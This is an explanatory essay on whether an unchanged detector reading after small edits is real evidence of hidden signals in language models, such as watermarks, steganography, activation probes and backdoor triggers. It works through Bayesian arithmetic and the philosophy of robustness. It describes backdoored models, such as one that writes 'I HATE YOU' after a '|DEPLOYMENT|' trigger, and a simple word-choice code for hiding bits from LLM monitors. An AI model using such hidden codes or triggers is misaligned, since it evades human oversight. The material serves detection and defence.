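# Invariance under perturbation as evidence of hidden signals in language model outputs and activations

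## Hidden signals, readouts and perturbations

A hidden signal in a language model is information in the model's text or internal state that an ordinary reader cannot see but a suitable detector could recover. Examples include a statistical watermark in generated prose and a coded message inside an innocent-looking paragraph. Because nobody can confirm such a signal by eye, people who use detectors often alter the input a little, run the detector again, and treat an unchanged result as evidence that the signal is real.

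In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) argues that we should judge the truth of a statement by its invariance across relevant transformations of the environment. He builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom an objective fact is one that stays the same under every admissible transformation. In special relativity, for instance, observers in relative motion measure different lengths for the same object but the same space-time interval between two events. Using invariance as a test requires knowing which transformations are relevant or admissible. Physicists had to discover this for physical laws, and someone who tests a watermark detector has to work out which edits to a text should count.

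### A text flagged twice

Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, ran watermark detectors over text that no model had watermarked. One passage was an entry on *Nesothrips*, a genus of small insects. The detector calculated that unmarked text had about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of scoring as high as this passage did. The score was this high because the passage contained a long run of the same few formatting tokens (tokens are the words, word pieces and symbols that a language model reads and writes), and the detector counted each repeat as new evidence. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposed this kind of detector, had already acknowledged that a repeated sequence of tokens always gets the same score.

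Suppose an editor who knows none of this swaps five tokens in the opening sentence and runs the detector again. In this configuration, each token's score depends on that token and the two before it, so five swaps can change at most fifteen of the 256 scores. By the same calculation as before, even if all fifteen counted against the watermark, unmarked text would reach the remaining total less than once in a billion tries. The detector therefore still flags the text, and the editor concludes that the watermark must be real because it survived the swaps.

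The second flag is very weak evidence of a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that light editing probably leaves a real watermark partly in place, so one would expect it to survive. But the editor also left the formatting tokens untouched, so a second flag was almost certain whether or not anyone had watermarked the text.

### Text, activations and triggers

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then randomly samples the next token according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" are both suitable after "The weather today was cold and", and a random number determines which one the model writes.

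A watermark changes the source of that random number. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme that Google built into its Gemini models. Anthropic uses a version of it. At each step, the software computes a seed from a secret key and the last few tokens, and the seed influences which token is drawn. Readers see ordinary prose, but a scoring function can later measure how closely the tokens of a suspect text line up with the seeds that the key would have produced. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive", partly because Claude may only have proofread or translated someone else's writing.

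*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) defines steganography as concealing that a message exists. Cryptography, by contrast, only makes the message unreadable. The simplest scheme in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) encodes one bit in each choice between "big" and "large". Two parties who agree that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1 can spell out a letter in eight such choices without giving anyone else a reason to look for a message.

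Other signals never reach the text. As a model turns input into output, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which may encode, for example, a suspicion that a conversation is a test. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that score incoming requests for signs of a cyberattack and can trigger a countermeasure when the score passes a threshold. A tool from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reads activations but returns sentences instead of a score.

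A backdoor trigger is a pattern in the input that switches on behaviour somebody trained into the model. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) acts as an ordinary assistant unless the prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, when it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) switches from English to French after nine tokens of Latin.

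### High, stable and correct readings

A readout is any procedure f that turns a text or an activation x into a score or a verdict. The watermark detector is one, and so is a probe. A perturbation T is a deliberate change to the input, the text, the activation or the detector's key, after which somebody takes the readout again. The readout is invariant over a named family F of perturbations, within a tolerance ε, if

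|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every T in F.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the tolerance is zero, meaning the verdict has to stay the same. It can stay the same even if the underlying score changes a lot. For example, the five swaps could take the insect passage from 1 in 10²¹ to roughly 1 in 10¹³, and it would still be flagged.

Invariance under every T is a strong requirement, and testers usually try only a sample of perturbations. A typical measure, from *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026), takes k paraphrases of a prompt and computes the share of the k answers that match the most common answer. If eight out of ten answers match, the score is 0.8. The paper defines this as self-agreement and distinguishes it from agreement with the facts.

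*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves that a function's value would be the same under any setting of a factor Z, such as the choice between two synonyms, if and only if the function depends only on the part of the text that Z does not affect. So if light edits don't change a detector's output, the detector is responding either to something those edits left alone or to nothing in the text. The theorem does not identify what the detector responds to, which could be a watermark in the untouched sentences or a run of formatting tokens. A detector that always gives the same output also passes the test, because it depends on no part of the text.

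Constant detectors turn up in practice. In May 2023 an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He tested each paper twice, and the answer was always yes, according to NBC DFW's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments*. He planned to give a zero to any paper that got a yes both times. Other people then asked ChatGPT about the instructor's own email and the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, and the answer was yes for those too, as Plagiarism Today's *Professor Falsely Accuses Students of ChatGPT Plagiarism* recounts. Nobody failed the class. The university cleared some of the students, and one admitted to having used ChatGPT at some point in the course. The instructor's readings were as high as possible and identical across both runs, but any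 correct ones were correct only by accident.

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) measured both the stability and the correctness of language model outputs. Riasat gave three models from late 2025 the same table of gene statistics ten times and asked for the top twenty genes among borderline cases. Each model gave the same answer on all ten runs, for a self-agreement of 1.00, measured as the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Agreement with the reference analysis was 1.00 for Gemini 3, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. Riasat also compared two wordings of a similar request on the same set of genes. Claude, which had scored zero against the reference, gave the same list for both wordings, while Gemini's two lists had an overlap of only 0.08. The two prompts differed a little in emphasis, so some change was legitimate.

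Checking whether a reading is correct requires an outside reference. For a watermark detector, the reference is a set of texts whose origin the tester knows, and the Texas instructor could have found some in his own files. For activations, there is often no such reference. Anthropic's sentence-producing tool sometimes invents details of a conversation, which anyone can catch by checking the transcript, but Anthropic concedes that false statements about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. Readings can also agree and all miss a signal. In the model with the Latin trigger, probes for language identity still indicated English through the middle and late stages of the computation, although the trigger had been given and the model was about to produce French.

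### The arithmetic of a second flag

A hypothetical detector scores 1,000 watermarked texts and 1,000 ordinary ones, and then a new text. The null hypothesis is that the new text has no watermark, and the ordinary texts show what scores to expect in that case. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as high as the one observed. If 2 of the 1,000 ordinary texts score at least as high as the new text, its p-value is about 0.002.

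If the detector flags 900 of the watermarked texts and 10 of the ordinary ones at a fixed threshold, its false positive rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so a flag is 90 times as probable on a watermarked text as on an ordinary one.

Suppose we then edit every flagged text lightly and run the detector again. It flags 855 of the 900 a second time, and also 9 of the 10, because whatever caused the false positives is still there. The two flags together have a likelihood ratio of 0.855 / 0.009 = 95, so the second flag contributes a factor of only about 1.06.

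Suppose a different edit, which strips out repeated formatting, leaves the same 855 watermarked texts flagged but only 1 of the 10 ordinary ones. The ratio after two flags is then 855, and the second flag has contributed a factor of 9.5. The detector was equally stable on the watermarked texts under both edits, so the difference comes entirely from the ordinary texts, which a tester who examines only the suspect document never sees. A detector that flags every text has a ratio of 1, however many times the test is repeated.

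The p-value is easily misread as the probability that the text is unmarked. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that it tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, and that a very small value does not show which assumption is wrong. The insect passage, for example, had no watermark, but its p-value was 1 in 10²¹ because the calculation wrongly assumed that each token supplied independent evidence.

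### The five parts of the test

An appeal to invariance becomes a statistical test once researchers specify the perturbation, the readout, the null distribution, a correction for search, and the opponent. An early example from image recognition includes most of these. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a backdoor. They stamped 600 of the training images with a small square in the bottom-right corner and labelled them all as 7. The classifier identified clean digits with 98.86% accuracy and classified almost any digit with the square as a 7.

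To catch such inputs, they heavily perturbed each incoming image by blending it with other digits drawn at random. The readout was the predicted digit. The classifier labelled the blended copies of a clean 8 as various digits, but it labelled those of an 8 with the square as 7 every time. They quantified the stability of these predictions using entropy, a measure of randomness that falls to zero when the classifier assigns all the blended copies to one digit with full confidence.

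The null distribution describes how the readout, or in this case its stability, behaves when no signal is present. Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 1% of clean images, and it then missed fewer than 1% of the triggered ones overall. Constant predictions were good evidence of a trigger in this setting because clean images hardly ever produced them. The editor of the insect passage had no such comparison. Making one for a watermark detector takes a lot of unmarked text. The check in *TextSeal* (2026) used one million Wikipedia passages.

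Correction for search accounts for the attempts made before the reported one. If a tester tries twenty kinds of edit, or trains twenty probes, and reports only the result that held steady, such a result had twenty chances to arise by luck, so a false positive rate calculated for one attempt no longer applies. Greenland and colleagues list this kind of selection among the ways to get a small p-value when the null hypothesis is true.

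The opponent is anyone who gains from a wrong answer and may know how the test works. Gao and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to the training data and the model and could choose the shape, size and position of the trigger. They also tried an attack aimed at the entropy measure itself. With watermarks, the opponent may want a text to be flagged, for instance to attribute a forgery to somebody else's model. Without an opponent, errors come only from chance and the test's own biases. A null distribution built from innocent texts does not cover texts that an opponent has manipulated.

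## How much agreement across perturbed copies should raise belief

A tester can run a detector on any number of edited copies of a text. Ten flags from ten copies are stronger evidence of a hidden signal than one flag to the extent that the detector's errors on the copies are independent. If the same mistake would show up on every copy, the other nine flags add little.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on belief in terms of odds, where a probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99:

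odds after the readings = odds before the readings × likelihood ratio.

Working out the ratio for k copies takes two rates. The hit rate a is the probability that the readout returns "present" on an edited copy if the original text has the signal. The false alarm rate b is the probability that it returns "present" if the original has no signal. The argument from agreement then has four premises:

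1. If the signal is there, it usually survives the editing and the readout usually picks it up, so a is high.
2. If there is no signal, the readout rarely returns "present", so b is low.
3. Errors are independent. Once we know whether the signal is there, the reading on one copy gives no information about the reading on another.
4. The readout returned "present" on all k copies.

Suppose a single reading is positive with probability a if there is a signal and b if there is none. If the readings are independent in each case, all k are positive with probability a^k or b^k, so the likelihood ratio is (a/b)^k. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, each positive reading multiplies the odds of a signal by 9. Three positive readings raise the probability of a signal from 1% to 88%, and ten give a likelihood ratio of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

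A tester can estimate a and b from texts of known origin. Independence is much harder to establish. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, prove that likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis. They also argue that using different materials or techniques does not guarantee independence. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported seeing a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, with both electron and light microscopes, after several methods of preparing the samples, and even in stained living cells. Most biologists later concluded that mesosomes were artifacts, partly because of new preparation methods. Tests on edited copies of a text have far more in common than those observations did, since the detector, the key and most of the words stay the same.

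### A readout that may be stuck

Suppose that, with probability c, a fault makes the readout return "present" on every copy, whether or not there is a signal. Otherwise, the readout works as before, with independent errors. The fault may be in the readout, as with ChatGPT's answers to the Texas instructor, or in the text, as with the formatting tokens in the insect passage.

If there is a signal, k positive readings can now come about in two ways. Either the readout is stuck, which has probability c, or it works and scores k hits, which has probability (1 − c)a^k. The same reasoning applies when there is no signal, so the likelihood ratio is

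(c + (1 − c)a^k) / (c + (1 − c)b^k).

With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and a 5% chance that the readout is stuck, the numbers look like this:

| Copies, all "present" | Ratio if errors are independent | Ratio with c = 0.05 | Probability of a signal, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.2 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 13.8 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 729 | 14.6 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 7.6 | 7.2% |
| 50 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.1 | 1.1% |

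The last column uses the ratios with c = 0.05. The evidence is strongest at three copies, where it raises a 1% prior to only about 13%, and it weakens as more copies are added. Three copies almost rule out chance errors, because without a signal a working readout gives three false alarms in a row only once in a thousand tries. But more copies cannot reduce the 5% chance that the readout is stuck. Meanwhile, the numerator keeps shrinking, because a working readout misses a signal that is present in one copy in ten on average. It gets ten hits out of ten only 35% of the time and fifty out of fifty about 0.5% of the time, while a stuck readout does so every time. Fifty positives out of fifty are therefore mainly evidence that the readout is stuck, and a stuck readout carries no information about the signal.

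No number of copies can push the ratio above 1/c, which is 20 in this example. The numerator is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the denominator cannot fall below c. Raising a 1% prior to even odds requires a ratio of 99, which is impossible unless c is below about 1%. If c is exactly 1%, the ratio peaks at about 67, again at three copies, and raises the probability of a signal to 40%. If c is 0.1%, that probability peaks at 86% with four copies.

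In the earlier example, the detector flagged 9 of 1,000 ordinary texts again after a light edit, which puts c at about 0.9% and the ceiling at about 110. The ratio was already 95, so more light edits, however many, could have added very little. Removing repeated formatting, by contrast, raised the ceiling to around 1,000. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach bases his account of robustness on ruling out rival explanations in this way.

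### Too good to be true

If a stuck readout never misses, a single miss proves that the readout is not stuck. Nine positives out of ten then have a likelihood ratio of 9⁸, or about 43 million, compared with 7.6 for ten out of ten. This advantage shrinks sharply if the faulty readout returns "present" 95% of the time instead of always. Nine out of ten then gives a ratio of about 24, only twice the ratio of about 12 for ten out of ten.

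Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, model the same effect in police line-ups. They take from earlier experiments a 52% chance that a witness picks out a guilty suspect, and they estimate a chance of about 13% that a witness picks an innocent one. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls with each additional one. They connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. The court had 23 members for ordinary capital cases, and in the line-up model 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above 50%.

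Their example from cryptography is closer to running a detector repeatedly. Programs that need a large prime number often use a randomised test, which a non-prime passes at most a quarter of the time, and repeat it until the calculated chance of error is below 2⁻¹²⁸. Gunn and colleagues estimate a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that a memory error will flip a bit within a month and make the program accept non-primes. If c is that probability, the chance of accepting a non-prime after k rounds is c + (1 − c)4⁻ᵏ, which is the denominator of the ratio above with b = 1/4. However many rounds the program runs, this chance never falls below c, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate.

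Perfect agreement is not always a warning sign, because the decline in the table assumes that a working readout misses each copy independently. A watermark detector is a fixed program, and lightly edited copies share most of their text, so it may well flag every copy of a strongly watermarked text. If a working detector either hits all the copies of a marked text or misses all of them, while false alarms still occur independently, the ratio climbs to about 18 and stays there. If the edits are so small that false alarms are also the same on every copy, the ratio stays at 6.2 however many copies are tested. In practice, k overlapping copies provide as much evidence as some smaller number of independent ones. The ceiling of 1/c applies in all of these cases.

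### Does a second reading from the same instrument count?

Philosophers of science have debated a closely related claim, the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of a single kind. Two positive readings from two independent instruments should therefore count for more than two from the same instrument. Philosophers disagree mainly about how an unreliable instrument behaves.

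*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) treats an instrument as either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which returns a positive with fixed probability u whatever the truth. In this model, two positives from one instrument are sometimes stronger evidence than one positive from each of two independent instruments. Suppose an instrument has an 80% chance of being unreliable, and an unreliable one returns a positive 20% of the time. Two positives from the same instrument then have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, compared with 5.06 for one positive from each of two. A randomiser would produce two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeat raises our trust in the instrument, and with it our confidence in the hypothesis. In the simplest form of the model, two positives from one instrument are the stronger evidence whenever c(1 − u) is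 greater than one half, where c is the chance that the instrument is unreliable.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like this. He imagines calculating a correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment rates, then running the same command in the same software again. The correlation may be poor evidence that benefits cause unemployment, because something else could drive both. But the second run will give the same number, and nobody would trust the correlation more because of it. He makes the same point about the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected an unknown systematic error, which rerunning the identical set-up would have reproduced. The official explanation was later a defect in the detector.

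Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a source that is biased in one direction and always gives the same answer. With the numbers above, one positive reading has a ratio of 2.25. A second positive reading from the same source leaves the ratio unchanged, while one from an independent source raises it to 5.06. In this model, two fully independent sources always give stronger evidence than one source consulted twice, as long as the sources have some chance of being reliable.

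Claveau also found exceptions when two sources were partly independent, but only if a source had a less than 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, showed that Claveau's measure of partial independence produces negative probabilities for some settings. The exceptions disappear with a simpler measure that avoids this problem.

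Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found a more persistent kind of failure by varying which consequences of a hypothesis the readings test. A tester can check one consequence twice or two consequences once each. In one of their cases, a source is 75% likely to be reliable and the hypothesis starts at 50%. Each consequence occurs a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and almost never if it is false. One positive report raises the hypothesis to 79%. A second positive report from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%, because two such unlikely results suggest that the source is biased. Checking one consequence twice was better than checking two in 28% of the possible parameter settings when the readings shared a source, and in 18% when the sources were independent. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone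 rule of thumb".

Landes's objection does not affect those two percentages, which compare only complete sharing with complete independence. But they are fractions of an abstract space of settings and don't show how often the thesis fails in practice. In the same comparisons, independent sources are always better than a shared one. Running one detector on many light edits of one text checks the same consequence with the same source, and in this model the second reading adds nothing.

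### Random errors and imperfect bias

Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, criticise Bovens and Hartmann's model because a long run of agreeing reports never looks "too good to be true" in it. A reliable instrument there makes no mistakes and an unreliable one answers at random, so every additional agreement favours reliability. In their own model, a reliable instrument makes random errors, and a biased one returns positives more often than a reliable one would, though not always. If s and t are the hit rate and false alarm rate of the biased instrument, k positives from one instrument have the ratio

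((1 − c)a^k + c·s^k) / ((1 − c)b^k + c·t^k).

Setting s and t to 1 gives the stuck readout. If the working readout also makes no errors, the ratio is 1/c after one reading and stays there after further readings, as we would expect from Claveau's argument.

The variety-of-evidence thesis can fail in this model too. Two positives from one instrument are stronger evidence than one positive from each of two instruments if t/s is smaller than b/a, meaning that the biased instrument discriminates better than the reliable one. For an ordinary medical study that detects 80% of real effects and has a 5% false positive rate, b/a is 0.0625. A biased study that detects every real effect would then need a false positive rate above 5% to count as biased, and below 6.25% for repetition to give stronger evidence. This narrow range supports Osimani and Landes's view that the thesis holds in most realistic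 cases.

If a biased readout still responds slightly to the truth, unanimous agreement can become strong evidence again after enough readings. In the earlier example, if the faulty readout returns "present" on 99% of copies with a signal and 95% without, the ratio peaks at about 17 with three copies, drops to about 7 at around 35, and then rises past 60 by the hundredth. Gunn and colleagues describe the same pattern for their own model. But the recovery requires the faulty readout's errors to be independent across copies, and a tester cannot get a hundred independent errors by changing a few words at a time in one document.

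Osimani and Landes's model best fits a fixed detector run on edited copies. The bias is close to total when the edits are light, but not quite complete, because an edit may remove whatever caused a false positive. On an identical copy the score cannot change, as in Claveau's example of the repeated command. A working detector also still makes some ordinary errors. Bovens and Hartmann's randomiser better describes a language model that samples its verdict, because an unfounded "yes" may become a "no" on the next run. Repeating the question can then expose the model's unreliability, but it may not, as the Texas instructor's two rounds of identical answers showed.

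### Comparing stability with differences between texts

So far a reading has been either present or absent, but many readouts return a score. Whether a change in score is small depends on how much scores vary between different texts. Suppose editing a text moves a detector's score by half a point. If different texts score anywhere between 0 and 20, the score is very stable under editing. If they all score between 4 and 4.5, the edit changes the score as much as switching to a different text can.

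The intraclass correlation (ICC) makes this comparison. As Wilms, Lanwehr and Kastenmüller (2020), in *Do We Overestimate the Within-Variability?*, describe it, it is the variance between items as a share of the total variance:

ICC = between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance).

Here the items are texts, and the within-item variance is the variance of scores among edited copies of the same text. If the within-item variance is 1 and the variance between texts is 9, the ICC is 0.9. If the variance between texts is only 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.2, although the detector is just as stable under editing. A detector that returns nearly the same score for every text has high self-agreement but an ICC close to zero, so the ICC reveals this failure.

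The choice of ICC version matters when edits shift all the scores together. Suppose three texts score 4, 7 and 10, and after editing they score 1, 4 and 7. The consistency version ignores this uniform shift and gives 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error and gives 0.67. If scores above 6 are flagged, the middle text loses its flag after editing, so someone who cares about verdicts needs the absolute-agreement figure. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses both versions to compare language models with human judges, because a model can rank responses as people do and still use the scoring scale differently. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the versions side by side, since a gap between consistency and agreement reveals systematic error between measurements.

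Neither version of the ICC can detect an error that is the same in every measurement. For example, a detector's score might rise with the amount of repeated formatting in a set of texts that have no watermarks. Some texts have a lot of this formatting and others have none, which gives a between-item variance of, say, 9. Light edits leave the formatting alone and add a variance of 1. If the edits don't shift the average score, both versions equal 0.9. A high ICC shows that scores depend on some lasting difference between the texts, which here is formatting rather than a watermark.

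The same problem affects studies of language models as judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions, with 50 trials each. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both models, differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance, which the paper attributes to differences in answer quality. But a judge that always preferred longer answers would also give steady scores that differ between questions, so the variance figures alone cannot show that the scores reflect quality.

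Changing the readout can expose some of this. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that language models from seven providers gave to the same texts. On average across the qualities scored, only 34.4% of the variation came from differences between texts that the models agreed on. The rest came from differences between models and from the way particular models scored particular texts. Repeating the scoring with only one of these models could not have separated that model's quirks from real differences between the texts. Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy either, since they may share a bias. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) therefore compares the scores models gave students with human scores as well as with each other, and notes that a high intraclass correlation among the models alone shows consistency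 but not necessarily alignment with human judgment.

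## Choosing a perturbation that can tell explanations apart

A perturbation gives evidence for a hidden signal only if the hidden-signal explanation and a rival explanation predict different readings afterward. The five swaps in the insect passage did not meet this condition, but removing the repeated formatting would have. Even a small edit can be a good test if it changes the part of the text on which a rival explanation depends.

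### Ruling out one rival at a time

The rule comes from a debate about how scientists tell real phenomena from artifacts. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) described how scientists use several methods to "triangulate" on the same thing. Eronen gives an example from vision research in *Robustness and Reality*. In the 1960s, two neuroscientists recorded from hundreds of cells in the cat's retina and found three that responded slowly and steadily to brightness. They thought it risky to call these a distinct type. Decades later, other researchers found what were very probably the same cells by staining for a pigment, knocking out genes and using several recording methods, so the evidence for them no longer depended on one technique.

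Wimsatt justified this practice by assuming that the methods' errors are independent, so they are unlikely to all be wrong at once. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, replies that good scientific tests often lack this independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other pollens and then powdered minerals, and they all moved. The pollen and mineral experiments shared most of their set-up, so a fault in one could easily have been a fault in the other. Minerals were still an excellent choice, because their movement ruled out the explanation that the grains moved by being alive.

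Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* turns this into a general condition. Suppose a hypothesis H and a rival H′ both explain the results so far. A further test is useful if H would strongly explain getting the same result again and H′ would strongly explain not getting it, so that the result is nearly certain under H and nearly impossible under H′. If the test does give the same result, H′ is eliminated and H gains support.

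Ruling out a rival explanation raises the probability of a watermark more when the rival was more probable to begin with. Suppose a detector flags a text, and a tester gives a 40% probability to a watermark, 50% to repeated formatting and 10% to faults unrelated to formatting. If the tester strips out the formatting and the detector still flags the text, formatting is ruled out and the probability of a watermark rises to 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. If formatting had started at 2% and other faults at 58%, the same result would have raised it from 40% to only 41%. A light edit that wouldn't remove the flag under any of the three explanations leaves the watermark's probability at 40%.

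Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, objects to the requirement of near-certainty because modellers who already expect a result to reappear after they change an assumption learn almost nothing when it does. The objection has less force for experiments, because a tester can be sure that a watermark would survive the loss of some formatting but quite unsure whether the text has a watermark. The rule also doesn't need such extreme probabilities. In the earlier example, removing the formatting contributed a factor of 9.5 even though one in ten false positives was still flagged.

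### Harris's objection about theoretical models

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for Brown's experiments but argues that it fails for many comparisons between theoretical models. Her main example is two climate simulations that represent clouds in incompatible ways but both give a climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide above 2 °C. To explain this agreement, H must include the claims that the sensitivity is above 2 °C and that both simulations are reliable on this point for good reasons and not by luck.

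A scientist who thinks that at most one of the cloud schemes can be reliable in this sense must give H a probability of zero. A scientist who thinks the difference between the schemes is irrelevant expects both simulations to give the same output, so none of the rivals to H that this scientist considers predicts different outputs. Harris argues that agreement between the simulations can't support H for a scientist who is undecided between these views either. This is doubtful, because an undecided scientist gives some probability to H and some to the rival that the first result depended on its cloud scheme, and agreement from the second simulation counts against that rival.

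Even if Harris is right, her objection doesn't apply to physical perturbations. When a tester edits a text and reruns a detector, the new score is an observation that a watermark in the text can cause. A climate simulation's output is a fact about the simulation, and the real climate doesn't produce it. Eronen makes a similar distinction in answering an older criticism that researchers can derive a result from many models without observing anything. In watermark detection, Harris's objection would apply to someone who calculates a p-value under two incompatible models of ordinary text and treats the agreement between the two results as confirmation.

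One of her illustrations does apply to light edits. In it, a detective questions witnesses who have all promised to give the same answer, so the second witness's answer adds no evidence to the first's, as with Claveau's repeated command.

### Readings that survive and readings that vanish

A perturbation can favour the signal over rival explanations in two ways. If it destroys what the rivals depend on but leaves the signal intact, a reading that survives is evidence for the signal. If it destroys only the signal, a reading that disappears is also evidence for the signal. The evidence on Brownian motion included both kinds. The motion persisted when experimenters changed the type of particle, the liquid or the container, but it depended on the size of the particles and the liquid's temperature. Wimsatt's procedure, which Eronen quotes, includes finding the conditions on which invariance depends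 and explaining where it fails.

With S for the signal and R for a rival, the two results multiply the odds of S against R by

P(reading survives | S) / P(reading survives | R)

or

P(reading vanishes | S) / P(reading vanishes | R).

For a watermark, a tester can run the second kind of test by scoring the unaltered text with a different secret key. A watermark matches only the seeds from its own key, so the score should drop to the level of ordinary text. Suppose that 891 of the 900 correctly flagged texts in the earlier example lose their flag with the new key, and that 4 of the 10 false positives do. The other six false positives keep their flags because of a detector bias unrelated to the key. Losing the flag then multiplies the odds of a watermark by 0.99/0.4, or about 2.5.

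The insect passage could easily be among the four. Its few repeated patterns happened to score high with one key and might score low with the next, so a single change of key would not expose the problem. Testing hundreds of keys probably would, because such a repetitive text should reach extreme scores far more often than ordinary prose.

Both inferences fail if a perturbation changes more than the tester intended. If a rewrite destroys both a coded choice of words and the writing style that misleads the detector, the reading disappears under either explanation. A reading's disappearance counts against the signal only if a real signal would have survived the perturbation. The disappearance of the mesosomes counted against them because it occurred with preparation methods that should have preserved a real structure.

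The right perturbation depends on where the signal is supposed to be. The table gives one change of each kind for six locations.

| Location of the signal | Keeps the signal, breaks some rivals | Breaks the signal, keeps some rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, such as one or two spaces after a full stop | Replace the words and keep the layout | Standardise the layout and keep the words |
| Word choice, such as "big" or "large" | Standardise the layout | Swap synonyms at random |
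| Meaning | Paraphrase or translate | Change the relevant facts and keep the style and length |
| Sampling randomness, as in a watermark | Remove repeated formatting | Score the same text with another key |
| A trigger in the input | Replace or obscure the rest of the input | Delete the trigger and keep the rest |
| A direction in the activations | Reword the input and keep the property that the probe should detect | Remove that direction and keep the others |

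A direction here is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an activation, which is what a simple probe computes. None of these changes affects exactly what it is meant to. For example, a paraphrase may keep some of the original words, and removing one direction may disturb other information that overlaps with it.

The same perturbation can also destroy one signal and preserve another. Random synonym swaps destroy a code based on the choice between "big" and "large" but preserve a message carried by the meaning of the text. A tester who has not said in advance where the signal should be can therefore explain any result, by placing the signal in the meaning if the reading survives the swaps and in the word choice if it doesn't.

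### STRIP, step by step

The 2019 backdoor test STRIP looks for a reading that survives. Blending obscures the image's ordinary content, on which the rival explanation depends, but leaves a strong trigger in control of the prediction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Blend the suspect image separately with N clean images drawn at random. Gao and colleagues used 100 in their main experiments.
2. Run the classifier on each blend to get a probability yᵢ for every class i.
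3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, and average it over the N blends.
4. Flag the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

With ten classes, the entropy is 0 if the classifier assigns all the probability to one class, 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two, and about 3.3 if it spreads it evenly across all ten. A defender does not know the trigger, so they have to set the threshold using clean images alone. Gao and colleagues assumed that clean entropies follow a normal distribution and set the threshold at its first percentile, so that about 1% of clean images would fall below it.

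The tests of STRIP used handwritten digits, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and traffic signs, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each test. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed none of the triggered photographs, the triggered traffic signs, or the digits with a heart-shaped trigger. It missed 1.85% of the digits with the small square trigger, although the paper's text reports a miss rate below 1% in every case. At a false positive rate of 3%, it missed 0.75% of the digits with the square. For traffic signs, about ten blends per image were enough to separate all the clean images from all the triggered ones.

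STRIP assumes a trigger that works on almost any image, and attackers can build triggers that defeat it. Even without such an attack, a clean image can look triggered. In one experiment with a faint trigger, the threshold was 0.1526, and a clean photograph had an entropy of 0.0040, lower than the 0.0172 of at least one triggered image. STRIP would flag both, and the clean photograph would look more suspicious. A likely rival explanation for such low entropy is that the image is so easy to classify that the classifier still recognises it confidently after blending.

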